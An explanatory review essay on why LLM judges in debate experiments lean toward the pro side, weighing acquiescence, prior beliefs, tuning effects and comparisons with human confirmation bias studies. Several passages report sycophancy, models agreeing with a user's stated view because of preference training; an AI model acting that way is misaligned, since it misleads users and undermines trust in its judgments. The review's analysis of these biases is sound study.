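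The judges in Zahraei and colleagues' tests preferred the negations of harmful and false claims, and Radharapu and colleagues noticed that models tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections. Beliefs like these would make a judge favor the con side on a set of bold factual motions. A single judge could even lean pro on one set of motions and con on another, so two models that lean in opposite directions on different sets don't necessarily have different biases.

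Prior beliefs also don't explain why the lean nearly vanished under 1/−1 labels, since GPT-3.5's opinion of zoos shouldn't change when Ana is labeled "1" instead of "A". The model's strong preference for "−1" could have outweighed its beliefs in many debates, but the lean also shrank among the debates where swapping the labels didn't change the verdict.

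## Whether the preference comes from training data, tuning or instructions

Acquiescence and prior beliefs might describe what GPT-3.5 was doing when it favoured the pro side, but neither explains how the model developed this preference.

A judge model's lean towards the pro side could come from its training data, its tuning or its instructions. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably follow requests. The developer then tunes the base model, usually on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and after that on people's choices between pairs of answers (preference training). Whoever uses the finished model as a judge writes the instructions.

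### Three routes to the same verdict

Pretraining could produce the preference for the pro side. Writers usually state a claim in order to support it, so a model may learn to predict that a stated claim will turn out to be right. At the end of a debate about closing zoos, it would then assign a slightly higher probability to a win for the side that wanted them closed. The premise about writers is a guess, because nobody appears to have counted how often pretraining text affirms the claims it states. This explanation would be less likely if models with different pretraining all acquired the same preference from the same tuning.

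There is better evidence that models prefer certain labels. According to Hasan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that models favour common answer words and answers that appear often or late among the examples in a prompt. But a preference for a label helps pro and con about equally after a double shuffle.

Tuning could produce the pro-side bias if the example answers contain "yes" more often than "no", or if the people choosing between answers prefer agreeable ones. The model might then favour agreement when judging as well as in conversation. If the base model favoured the pro side as much as its tuned version, that would be evidence against this explanation.

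The instructions could contribute to the bias even if training left no general preference for pro. A judge that has to name a winner, with no definition of winning, may only check whether pro made a reasonable case. If so, rewording the task should change the bias, and a bias that survived every reasonable rewording would need another explanation. GPT-3.5's bias nearly disappeared with 1/−1 labels, which suggests that wording at least affects whether the bias appears, though the effect also depends on how the model responds to the wording.

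### Biases that appear after tuning

Early evidence pointed to tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned ones on three biases known from psychology. The most relevant is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. To measure it, the researchers compared the models' answers on short arguments about real things with their answers on matching arguments about invented ones, such as "zint".

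One score measures how much more often a model rejects an invalid argument when its conclusion is unbelievable. It was 0.04 for the original GPT-3, 0.55 for an instruction-tuned version, and 0.65 for a version also trained on human feedback. The last two are GPT-3.5 models, but older than the judge in the debate experiment. Tuning also raised the score from 0.05 to 0.31 in Mistral and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5.

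A base model that can't follow the task may give much the same answers whatever the argument is about. It would then score near zero, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a base model reasons without bias. Tuning might have created the bias, or it might have made the model competent enough to show it.

### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these possibilities with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that developers had originally used to tune each one, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They then proceeded as follows:

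1. They tuned each base model on its own data and on the other model's data, which gave four combinations.
2. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for twelve tuned models.
3. They measured 32 cognitive biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. This gave every model a list of 32 scores.
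4. They grouped the models by base model, then by tuning data, and checked which grouping put similar lists together.

The researchers measured the grouping with a silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the groups overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. When the researchers used scores for thousands of separate scenarios instead of one score per bias, grouping by base model still scored higher than grouping by tuning data (0.066 to 0.034), but both results were significant.

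The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but their results support a weaker claim. The silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models built on different base models were on average only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the effect of the base model isn't purely an effect of its pretraining text.

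The tuning was also lighter than usual. The researchers trained a limited set of added weights and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, which could have left more of the base model's behaviour intact. They partly answered this objection by analysing six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which again grouped by base model.

Belief bias shows how the 2023 and 2025 results fit together. The scores below measure how much more readily a model accepts a valid argument when its conclusion is believable:

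| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model had much of the bias. Tuning brought it out, but its direction depended on the base model and hardly at all on the tuning data. Pretraining could therefore contribute to a pro lean even if the base model is even-handed, because something in the base model could still determine the direction of the bias after tuning.

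None of the 32 biases is a tendency to agree with a motion. Belief bias is the closest to siding with a conclusion the model already accepts. The bandwagon effect is adopting a view because other people hold it. The list includes confirmation bias, but the average scores for the four combinations ranged only from −0.07 to 0.04. If status-quo bias affected debates at all, it would help con whenever the motion proposed a change.

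Cross-tuning also leaves out preference training, since Tulu-2 and Flan are both instruction data. This is a large omission, because preference training is particularly likely to encourage a tendency to agree.

Variation between random seeds is another reason for caution about any single model. OLMo's status-quo scores after tuning on Tulu-2 were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs that differed only in the seed. Part of GPT-3.5's lean could likewise be due to chance in the training run that OpenAI released.

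### A lean towards "no"

Research on moral dilemmas again points to tuning, but towards a bias that should help the con side. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, which had 490 human participants in the preprint, found that the models also tended to answer "no", while people didn't. GPT-4o was the exception among the models in the preprint.

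404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the bias with an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you're on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. The published study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 that links the biases to tuning. The version tuned for chat had the biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, didn't. Since Centaur was also tuned, the likely cause is what chat tuning teaches rather than tuning in general, at least in this family of models.

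Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found nearly the opposite on questions with right answers. They tested six base models and their tuned versions on question sets where "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. All twelve models leaned towards "no", and the tuned versions usually leaned less strongly. Tjuatja and colleagues also found in their survey experiment that training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes designed to trigger human-like biases.

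Bhatt and Ivanova's figures for Llama 3.1 8B show that tuning did two different things. The lean is the distance from an even split between "yes" and "no":

| Questions | Base: wrong answers | Base: lean | Tuned: wrong answers | Tuned: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 41.0% | 41.0 points | 13.4% | 13.1 points |
| Arithmetic | 25.8% | 20.3 points | 21.2% | 15.9 points |
| Properties of things | 21.0% | 18.5 points | 13.7% | 3.6 points |
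| Everyday situations | 34.1% | 30.5 points | 25.0% | 12.2 points |

The lean can't exceed the share of wrong answers. On reading comprehension it was about as large as that limit allowed, both before and after tuning, so almost every error went the same way. Tuning reduced the number of errors on reading comprehension and on the last two sets, but it made them less one-sided only on the last two. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so greater competence can't shrink the lean in the same way, which may be why the two studies disagree.

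A model can also prefer the word "no" without preferring the con side. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two preferences by varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which option came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Huang tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1.

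Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent lean towards "no" of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position, and the model had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting the proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no apparent lean, but with neutral labels it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such effect among the models. A bias like Sonnet's would not hurt the pro side if the judge answers with A or B, while one like Luna's could help the pro side if the judge treats a pro win as affirming the motion.

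### Sycophancy without anyone to please

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view because the user holds it. Preference training can reward this even if nobody intends it to. Suppose people comparing two equally good answers choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. A reward model, which learns to predict such choices, would score that answer about 0.2 higher, since ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2.

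In a standard form of preference training, the language model maximises this score minus a penalty, weighted by *β*, for moving away from its starting point. The best strategy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, even odds become about 7 to 1. A real training run won't reach this ideal exactly, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the model this way.

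Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured agreement after successive stages of training. The test used 20 everyday decisions, such as naming a cat, and compared a neutral question with one in which the user had already settled on an option. The table gives the rise in agreement, in percentage points:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
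|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 19 | 19 | 42 | 36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

Sycophancy does not enter every model at the same stage. Preference training more than doubled the effect in the largest model, which already showed much of it as a base model. In the two smaller models, most of the effect appeared earlier, during instruction tuning. The prior-belief gap that Zahraei and colleagues measured in Tulu 3 also grew during preference training, so this stage may strengthen more than one kind of agreement.

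Sycophancy in the strict sense can't explain GPT-3.5's lean towards the pro side, because Liu and colleagues' instructions include neither the user's opinion nor the motion. Trying to please the debaters wouldn't favour the pro side either, since they disagreed with each other.

The remaining possibility is that a model rewarded for agreeing with users learns to agree with claims in general. This acquiescence would come from preference training. Luna's bias toward the affirmative shows that a model can favour affirming a proposal when no user has expressed a view, but Huang's experiment can't show whether rewarding agreement with users caused it.

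Parikh's results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the version available in 2026, suggest that such a habit would be much weaker in a debate. When Parikh asked whether an option was "the better choice" without mentioning the alternative, the model answered yes 91% of the time. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a consistent model would have answered yes half the time. When the question named both options, the rate fell to 56%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell similarly, from 86% to 54%.

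The second figure is the better guide because a debate judge is always given both sides. It happens to match GPT-3.5's estimated share of pro verdicts, but with 20 decisions and four answers per question, neither 56% nor 54% is clearly different from 50%.

The two models differed more when the user expressed an opinion. When the prompt named both options and the user added "right?", GPT-3.5 agreed 85% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 48%. If sycophancy had affected the debate verdicts, GPT-3.5 would have been more likely than GPT-4 Turbo to favour the side it took to be the user's.

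### What the wording of the task can do

Instructions can shift a judge's verdicts by much more than six points. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers about videos matched the reference answers. For each of two data sets, they kept the same 200 answers and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt.

On the first data set, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. With two "yes" and two "no" verdicts among the examples, the judge accepted about 55%. With three "yes" verdicts and one "no", it accepted 86%, including 66 answers that people had rejected, and rejected only seven that people had accepted. With one "yes" and three "no" verdicts, it accepted 58%, almost the same as with balanced examples. The second data set showed the same pattern, and the examples with mostly "yes" verdicts raised the judge's acceptance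 rate to about 20 points above the human rate.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to an existing lean towards acceptance, which extra "yes" examples reinforce and extra "no" examples have to overcome. This explanation fits poorly with the balanced condition, in which the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The only set of mostly "yes" examples also covered a different mix of questions. A smaller test with a single example found a difference of five to seven points in the same direction.

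Liu and colleagues' prompt template had no worked examples, so examples can't have caused GPT-3.5's lean toward pro. But a developer who adds sample debates to a judge's prompt could create such a lean by choosing too many that pro won.

Even a seemingly harmless change in a prompt's wording can affect a judge's verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts meant to be equivalent, on ten questions with 20 trials each, and finds that the majority verdict changed for several questions. One prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the effect may not be due to phrasing alone. A model's bias under one prompt format is also a poor guide to its bias under another. Bhatt and Ivanova calculated corrections for models' answer biases under one format and applied them under another, and only 65 of 624 attempts kept at least 80% of the benefit.

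Asking a judge to reason can weaken some biases and leave others in place. In Huang's experiment, reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero. Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost nearly all its position bias but kept its preference for a word. Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose, while its apparent bias barely changed.

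When Sanayei and colleagues had models rank debate arguments, giving the models examples with written reasoning also reduced length and position biases. But in Zahraei and colleagues' tests, explicit reasoning often strengthened the influence of prior beliefs. GPT-3.5 returned more pro verdicts when it gave reasons, though this has the simpler explanation already described.

Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls and Luna produced none on 60.5%. An experimenter who compares settings without checking how much the model reasoned may be comparing conditions that barely differ.

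There is little evidence that giving a judge a definition of winning stops it from inventing its own, though in principle it should. Telling judges to assess only rhetoric didn't remove the prior-belief bias that Zahraei and colleagues measured, and Liu and colleagues' definition of winning had no significant effect on performance. A criterion such as "pro must prove the motion" could also change which side should win, so a difference between the judge's verdicts and the voters' could be called a bias only if the voters had used the same rule.

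Nobody appears to have measured whether allowing a tie changes a judge's lean toward pro or con. Huang's results give a reason to expect some effect, because the biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one answer. The model could call a tie in the close cases that a bias would otherwise decide.

The effect on the lean would depend heavily on whether it did so evenly. Suppose a judge sees 200 debates, of which 140 are clear and split equally between the sides. It gives pro 42 of the 60 close ones, so pro wins 112 debates, or 56%. If the judge instead declares all 60 close debates tied, pro wins 70 of the remaining 140 and the lean disappears. If it declares ties only in the 18 it would have given to con, pro wins 112 of 182, or 62%. Reporting only the debates with a winner would then make the lean look larger, so the results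 would need to include ties as well as wins.

### A source nobody has traced

No study found so far traces the pro-side preference to pretraining, tuning or instructions. The evidence for each comes from other tendencies, such as answering "no", accepting believable conclusions or agreeing with a user, and not all of these favor the pro side. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training data, so outsiders can't retrain the model with one part of the training changed. They could run the double shuffle on OLMo or Tulu, whose developers release a version after each stage of tuning, but apparently no one has.

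## Human confirmation bias, and whether the judge's preference qualifies

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's lean towards the pro side to confirmation bias, but psychologists use that name for several habits. One is looking mainly for evidence that fits a belief, and another is considering evidence on both sides but rating the agreeable evidence more highly. A judge could show either habit without the other, or favour the pro side for reasons unrelated to confirming a belief.

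### Looking for examples that fit

Psychologists often trace the idea of confirmation bias to a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students proposed other sets of three numbers and wrote down a reason for each. Wason told them whether each set fitted. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

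Most students first guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up in twos. Someone with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, and would get a yes every time, because numbers that go up in twos are also in increasing order. They could discover the mistake only by trying a set that broke their guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The 22 had tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing, compared with 8 for the successful six, and 15 of the 22 hadn't tried any set that conflicted with their reasons. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student proposed after Wason rejected a rule still fitted that rule.

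Wason's paper discusses "confirming evidence" but doesn't use the term "confirmation bias". Its main measure is the ratio of sets that conflicted with a student's reasons to sets that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who succeeded at once and 0.24 for the 22 who didn't. However, Wason compared each reason with its own set and every later one, so students who kept changing their minds scored well even if they never tried to refute their current idea. One successful student tried 6, 4, 2 as "even numbers decreasing in two's" and then 2, 6, 8 as "even numbers ascending". Both sets fit the reasons written beside them, and 2, 6, 8 conflicts only with earlier reasons.

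According to Nickerson's long review, *Confirmation Bias* (1998), Wetherick raised another objection in 1962, that a set of numbers doesn't show why someone chose it. A student might try 3, 5, 7 because it fits "going up in twos", or because it could rule out "even numbers".

Klayman and Ha (1987) made a more basic criticism in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They called the students' habit of testing cases that should fit the hypothesis a positive test strategy, and argued that it is often the best way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. It failed in the number puzzle because the guesses were narrower than the real rule. If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", someone who guessed "going up in twos" could have discovered the mistake only with a positive test such as 1, 3, 5, which fits the guess but not the rule.

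Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's rule also picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. Examining someone the rule picked out reveals an error 40% of the time. Examining one of the other 900 reveals an error only 4.4% of the time, because the 40 missed patients are hard to find among so many healthy people. In general, if a share *t* of cases have the property and the hypothesis picks out about the same share,

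chance that a positive test reveals an error ≈ (1 − *t*)/*t* × chance that a negative test does

Positive tests are therefore more informative whenever *t* is below one half, as it is for most diseases. By this argument, preferring them is a fault only when a negative test would be more likely to expose a mistake.

A debate judge doesn't choose its evidence, since the transcript contains both sides' speeches. It could share the students' habit only in a looser sense, perhaps by searching the transcript for points that favour pro.

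### Reading the same evidence differently

A better comparison is with people who read evidence someone else gathered. Lord, Ross and Lepper studied how students who disagreed about capital punishment read such evidence in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment and describe the original in detail.

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method couldn't explain the results. The students read a description of each study and some criticisms of it, then rated it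 on scales from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the study that found none was | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study they agreed with, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern in 118 people online.

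The students also reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their views, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents. This result is much less secure. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed, has found that the two groups moved apart. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which studies people read, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called a shift from a moderate view to an extreme one "a real but infrequent outcome".

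People can therefore give a lower rating to evidence they dislike and still let it change their minds. A judge might do the same, so a low score for Ben's speech wouldn't prove that the judge ignored it when choosing a winner.

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept agreeable arguments at face value and examine disagreeable ones closely. Edwards and Smith (1996) examined what causes the effect in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. If Lord and colleagues are right, a judge that favors closing zoos would find extra faults in Ben's speech without necessarily finding extra merit in Ana's. The opponents of capital punishment in the table seem to fit this pattern, since they gave the study they agreed with about zero and the other one −2.1.

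*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's beliefs about a political topic affected their ratings of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. If the voters on debate.org were similarly influenced by their beliefs, a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily more biased than they are.

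### A broader definition

Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" broadly to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". This definition covers both the number puzzle and the capital punishment experiment. It also covers people who test a hypothesis without believing it, so a judge could fit the definition without having an opinion about zoos.

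People usually show confirmation bias without realizing it. Lawyers and debaters build one-sided cases on purpose because their job is to do so, so Ana doesn't show confirmation bias when she leaves out the Arabian oryx. A judge might show it by overlooking the oryx when Ben mentions it.

Nickerson also separates motivated bias, in which people protect a belief they care about, from unmotivated bias, in which they have nothing at stake. Psychologists have documented both, so the comparison doesn't fail just because GPT-3.5 has no stake in what happens to zoos.

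Confirmation bias can favour either side. Someone who thinks a claim is false may look for evidence against it, and Nickerson counts this as a bias towards their own belief. A judge that rejects the motion and discounts Ana's evidence for it would have confirmation bias and lean towards con. Even if GPT-4's doubtful con lean were real, it wouldn't rule out confirmation bias in that model.

People can show one component of the bias without being hostile to the other side. They often ask how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis and forget to ask how well it fits the alternative. Suppose Ana cites a study in which captive elephants fell ill. She had a 90% chance of finding such a study if zoos do more harm than good, and an 80% chance if they don't, since some elephants fall ill anywhere. An undecided judge should now be only 53% confident that Ana is right, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈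 0.53. If it considered only the 90%, it would treat her case as nearly proved.

### Does understanding a claim mean accepting it?

Gilbert (1991), in *How Mental Systems Believe*, proposed that understanding a claim includes accepting it, so any doubt has to come afterwards. Most people assume instead that they first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, anyone who reads "Zoos should be closed" believes it for a moment, and someone too distracted to reconsider may go on believing it.

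The proposal is called the Spinozan theory of belief, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Steinberg, who writes about Spinoza's psychology, notes that researchers have debated it for several decades. One awkward consequence is that nobody could consider whether clouds are made of cotton candy without briefly believing that they are.

This process isn't confirmation bias, because it doesn't require a prior belief or a one-sided reading of the evidence. It would apply equally to "Zoos should stay open", so it is closer to acquiescence. It could still lead to confirmation bias if a judge accepted the motion on reading it and then treated Ben's speech as a threat to that belief. But the theory also applies to Ben's claims, so it doesn't predict a pro lean by itself.

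### The argument for the comparison

To say that GPT-3.5's pro lean came from something like human confirmation bias, one would have to show three things:

1. The judge takes up the motion as a belief or a hypothesis.
2. This changes how it weighs the speeches.
3. The changed weighing produces the extra pro verdicts.

Liu and colleagues measured only the extra pro verdicts. The argument tries to explain those verdicts, so they can't also prove its first two premises. A judge that favored some feature of pro speakers' writing could produce the same number of pro verdicts without any hypothesis about zoos or selective weighing.

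The first premise is doubtful because the judge's instructions left out the motion, and naming the sides "Pro" and "Con" gave pro no visible advantage. GPT-3.5 also answered with a single label, so there is no written reasoning to check for a hypothesis. It is unknown whether GPT-3.5 already believed many of the motions.

Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with an invented man gives the second premise some support, because what another model had learned about him changed how that model rated arguments. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask GPT-3.5 to rate the speeches separately, so we don't know how it weighed them.

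A judge can also have a strong belief and still weigh the speeches fairly. In the earlier example, con's better speeches lowered the odds of a judge that favoured pro from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge that discounts the con arguments because it disagrees with them might divide the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, and end at 3.3 to 1, or 77%. Both judges still think pro is right, so they would give the same verdict, but only the second has weighed the arguments selectively.

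Even if the first two premises were true, the third might not be. A judge that protects its own beliefs would favour pro overall only if it accepted more motions than it rejected. It would favour pro more generally if it adopted every motion as a working hypothesis, but that alone doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's lean nearly vanished when the labels were 1 and −1.

No experiment has established any of the three premises for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues suggested that confirmation bias might explain GPT-3.5's preference for the pro side. That remains possible, but their results don't support it over the simpler explanations.

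### Three judges that are hard to classify

Whether a hypothetical judge shows confirmation bias can depend on which definition of the human bias is used. One such judge always leans towards pro, even when the motion is reversed. Another leans towards the side it already agrees with. A third starts undecided, forms an impression from the opening speech and sticks to it. None of them matches the students in the number puzzle, because these judges don't choose their evidence.

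| Judge | Does it match the capital punishment experiment? | Does it fit Nickerson's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Always leans pro | No, because it has no steady belief to protect | Only if it treats each motion as a hypothesis and reads the speeches in its favour |
| Leans towards its own beliefs | Yes, if the beliefs change how it rates the speeches | Yes, on the same condition |
| Fixes on an early impression | Only partly, because those students had firm views before they read anything | Yes, if the impression changes how it reads the later speeches |

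The judge that always leans pro is the closest to what Liu and colleagues reported, but its preference is the hardest to call confirmation bias. It favours Ana under "Zoos should be closed" and Ben under "Zoos should stay open", so the preference can't come from an opinion about zoos. Gilbert's process might explain it if the judge read the motion first and failed to discard it.

The judge that leans towards its own beliefs is the strongest candidate for confirmation bias, but only if those beliefs change how it weighs the speeches. If it ignores the speeches and votes for the side it agrees with, its prior-belief bias would be severe, but "confirmation bias" would be a poor description because it hasn't interpreted the evidence.

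Confirmation bias can arise during a debate if the judge fixes on an early impression. It might find Ana's opening convincing and then read Ben's reply as an attempt to explain away something it now accepts. Nickerson writes that people may treat evidence fairly before they take a position and become "highly biased afterward". The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Confirmation bias* cites his review in linking the bias to primacy effects, in which people rely too much on what they read first. But a judge could give early text more weight without having formed an opinion, and its verdicts might look the same.

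A judge that fixes on an early impression would favour whoever speaks first, but that advantage cancels out between the sides when each speaks first equally often. GPT-3.5 favoured the last speaker. The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* favoured the first speaker, so they are better candidates for confirmation bias.

### Giving models the number puzzle

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models directly for confirmation bias. They adapted the number puzzle for eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice, once with written reasoning and once without. Each of the 80 games began with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The model guessed the rule, proposed a new set of numbers and learned whether it fitted, repeating these steps for up to 45 turns. It succeeded if it guessed the rule correctly at any point.

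The researchers had a language model turn each guess into a short program, which checked whether the next set fitted the guess. They report the ratio of conflicting sets to fitting ones. The table converts this ratio into the share of sets that fitted the model's own guess.

| Model | Sets that fitted its own guess | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 58% | 23% |
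| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 73% |

All eleven models mostly proposed sets that fitted their guesses. GPT-4o averaged 0.00 turns in the games it solved, which implies that it solved them all on its first guess, before testing anything.

Jhaveri and colleagues found that models succeeded more often when they proposed more sets that conflicted with their guesses, and concluded that reducing the bias helps. But turning on reasoning made all three Qwen models more successful while also making them propose more sets that fitted their guesses, so reasoning must have helped in some other way.

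The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias. A model that proposed random numbers would look unbiased, because few random sets fit a narrow guess, but it would learn slowly. Klayman and Ha's objection also applies, because a positive test, one that fits the guess, can still prove the guess wrong. For the example rule "all prime numbers", a model that guessed "all odd numbers" could discover its mistake by testing 9, 15, 21. The researchers acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes positive tests less useful.

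The paper also tests two instructions that psychologists developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to choose a property of the last set and reverse it. "Dual goal" names both the hidden rule and its opposite, so the model has two rules to discover. The paper reports that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the results for the six models that reasoned in writing. In the paper's table, the other five solved 19% of games without help, 25% when thinking in opposites and only 13% with the dual goal.

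People also do better when given two named rules. In an experiment Klayman and Ha describe, they treated the rules as separate hypotheses and looked for positive examples of each, which was enough to reveal the answer. They made even fewer negative tests than usual, so the improvement did not come from seeking more conflicting cases.

The models' habit seems to carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own "think in opposites" games. It then got better at correcting wrong answers in a mathematics competition, and its final score after up to five retries rose from 33% to 60%. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. But repeating a failed solution only loosely resembles confirmation bias, and practice at changing approach might reduce the repetition even if the two are unrelated.

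### Testing how models treat evidence

Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish choosing evidence from evaluating it. A debate judge only evaluates it, so their results are a weak guide to how a model would judge Ana and Ben.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a more relevant test. It presents a model with arguments against a management decision and compares the model's responses when it has already made the decision with its responses when the decision is still open. A model that gives the same arguments less weight after deciding has something like confirmation bias in evaluation.

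The test was part of a set covering 30 biases, with 1,000 cases for each. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.00 for confirmation bias. The four groups of models that Itzhak and colleagues tuned also averaged close to zero. In the number puzzle, however, GPT-4o proposed sets that fitted its guess 80% of the time. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and errors in opposite directions can average to zero. Still, a model that tests its ideas one-sidedly may evaluate arguments fairly.

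Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Their example for confirmation bias describes someone with a fever who thinks it is "probably the flu". A doctor mentions signs of strep throat but says it is too early to tell. The model must choose between asking for flu medicine and asking for strep medicine, and choosing flu medicine counts as biased.

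Some models almost never gave the biased answer on questions testing confirmation bias. Microsoft's phi-4 avoided it 98.9% of the time and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini 99.1%. Phi-3.5-mini's score is surprising because it avoided the biased answer only 26.2% of the time on questions about framing. The scoring method may have raised its confirmation bias score, because irrelevant answers counted as resisting the bias.

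The flu example is also ambiguous evidence of confirmation bias. Choosing flu medicine may be reasonable if flu really is more likely. And the first diagnosis belongs to the person in the story, so a model that accepts it may be trusting the description it was given rather than defending a belief of its own.

### When the belief is in the question

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, cite Nickerson's definition but study what they call "input confirmation bias", a model's tendency to reinforce the preferred answer implied by a prompt.

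Kim and Torr's main example is the food additive MSG, which is safe in small doses. If a user asks which health risks scientists have proved that MSG causes, the model is likely to describe risks instead of correcting the assumption. Kim and Torr rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Some versions assumed either the truth or the myth, some asked for evidence that supported or challenged a claim, and some asked why something had or hadn't been proved. The models' accuracy varied substantially with the wording.

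The paper describes a model's answer as a mixture of possible responses, each depending on a hidden factor *θ*, such as how the model has interpreted the task:

P(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | prompt, *θ*) P(*θ* | prompt) d*θ*

Kim and Torr treat confirmation bias as a systematic change in P(*θ* | prompt), the weight each factor receives, when the prompt favours one side. But a good response to a new request could involve the same kind of change. Someone who asks for evidence against MSG should get a different answer from someone who asks for evidence in its favour. The formula can't distinguish bias from following instructions without a further standard, such as whether the answer is true.

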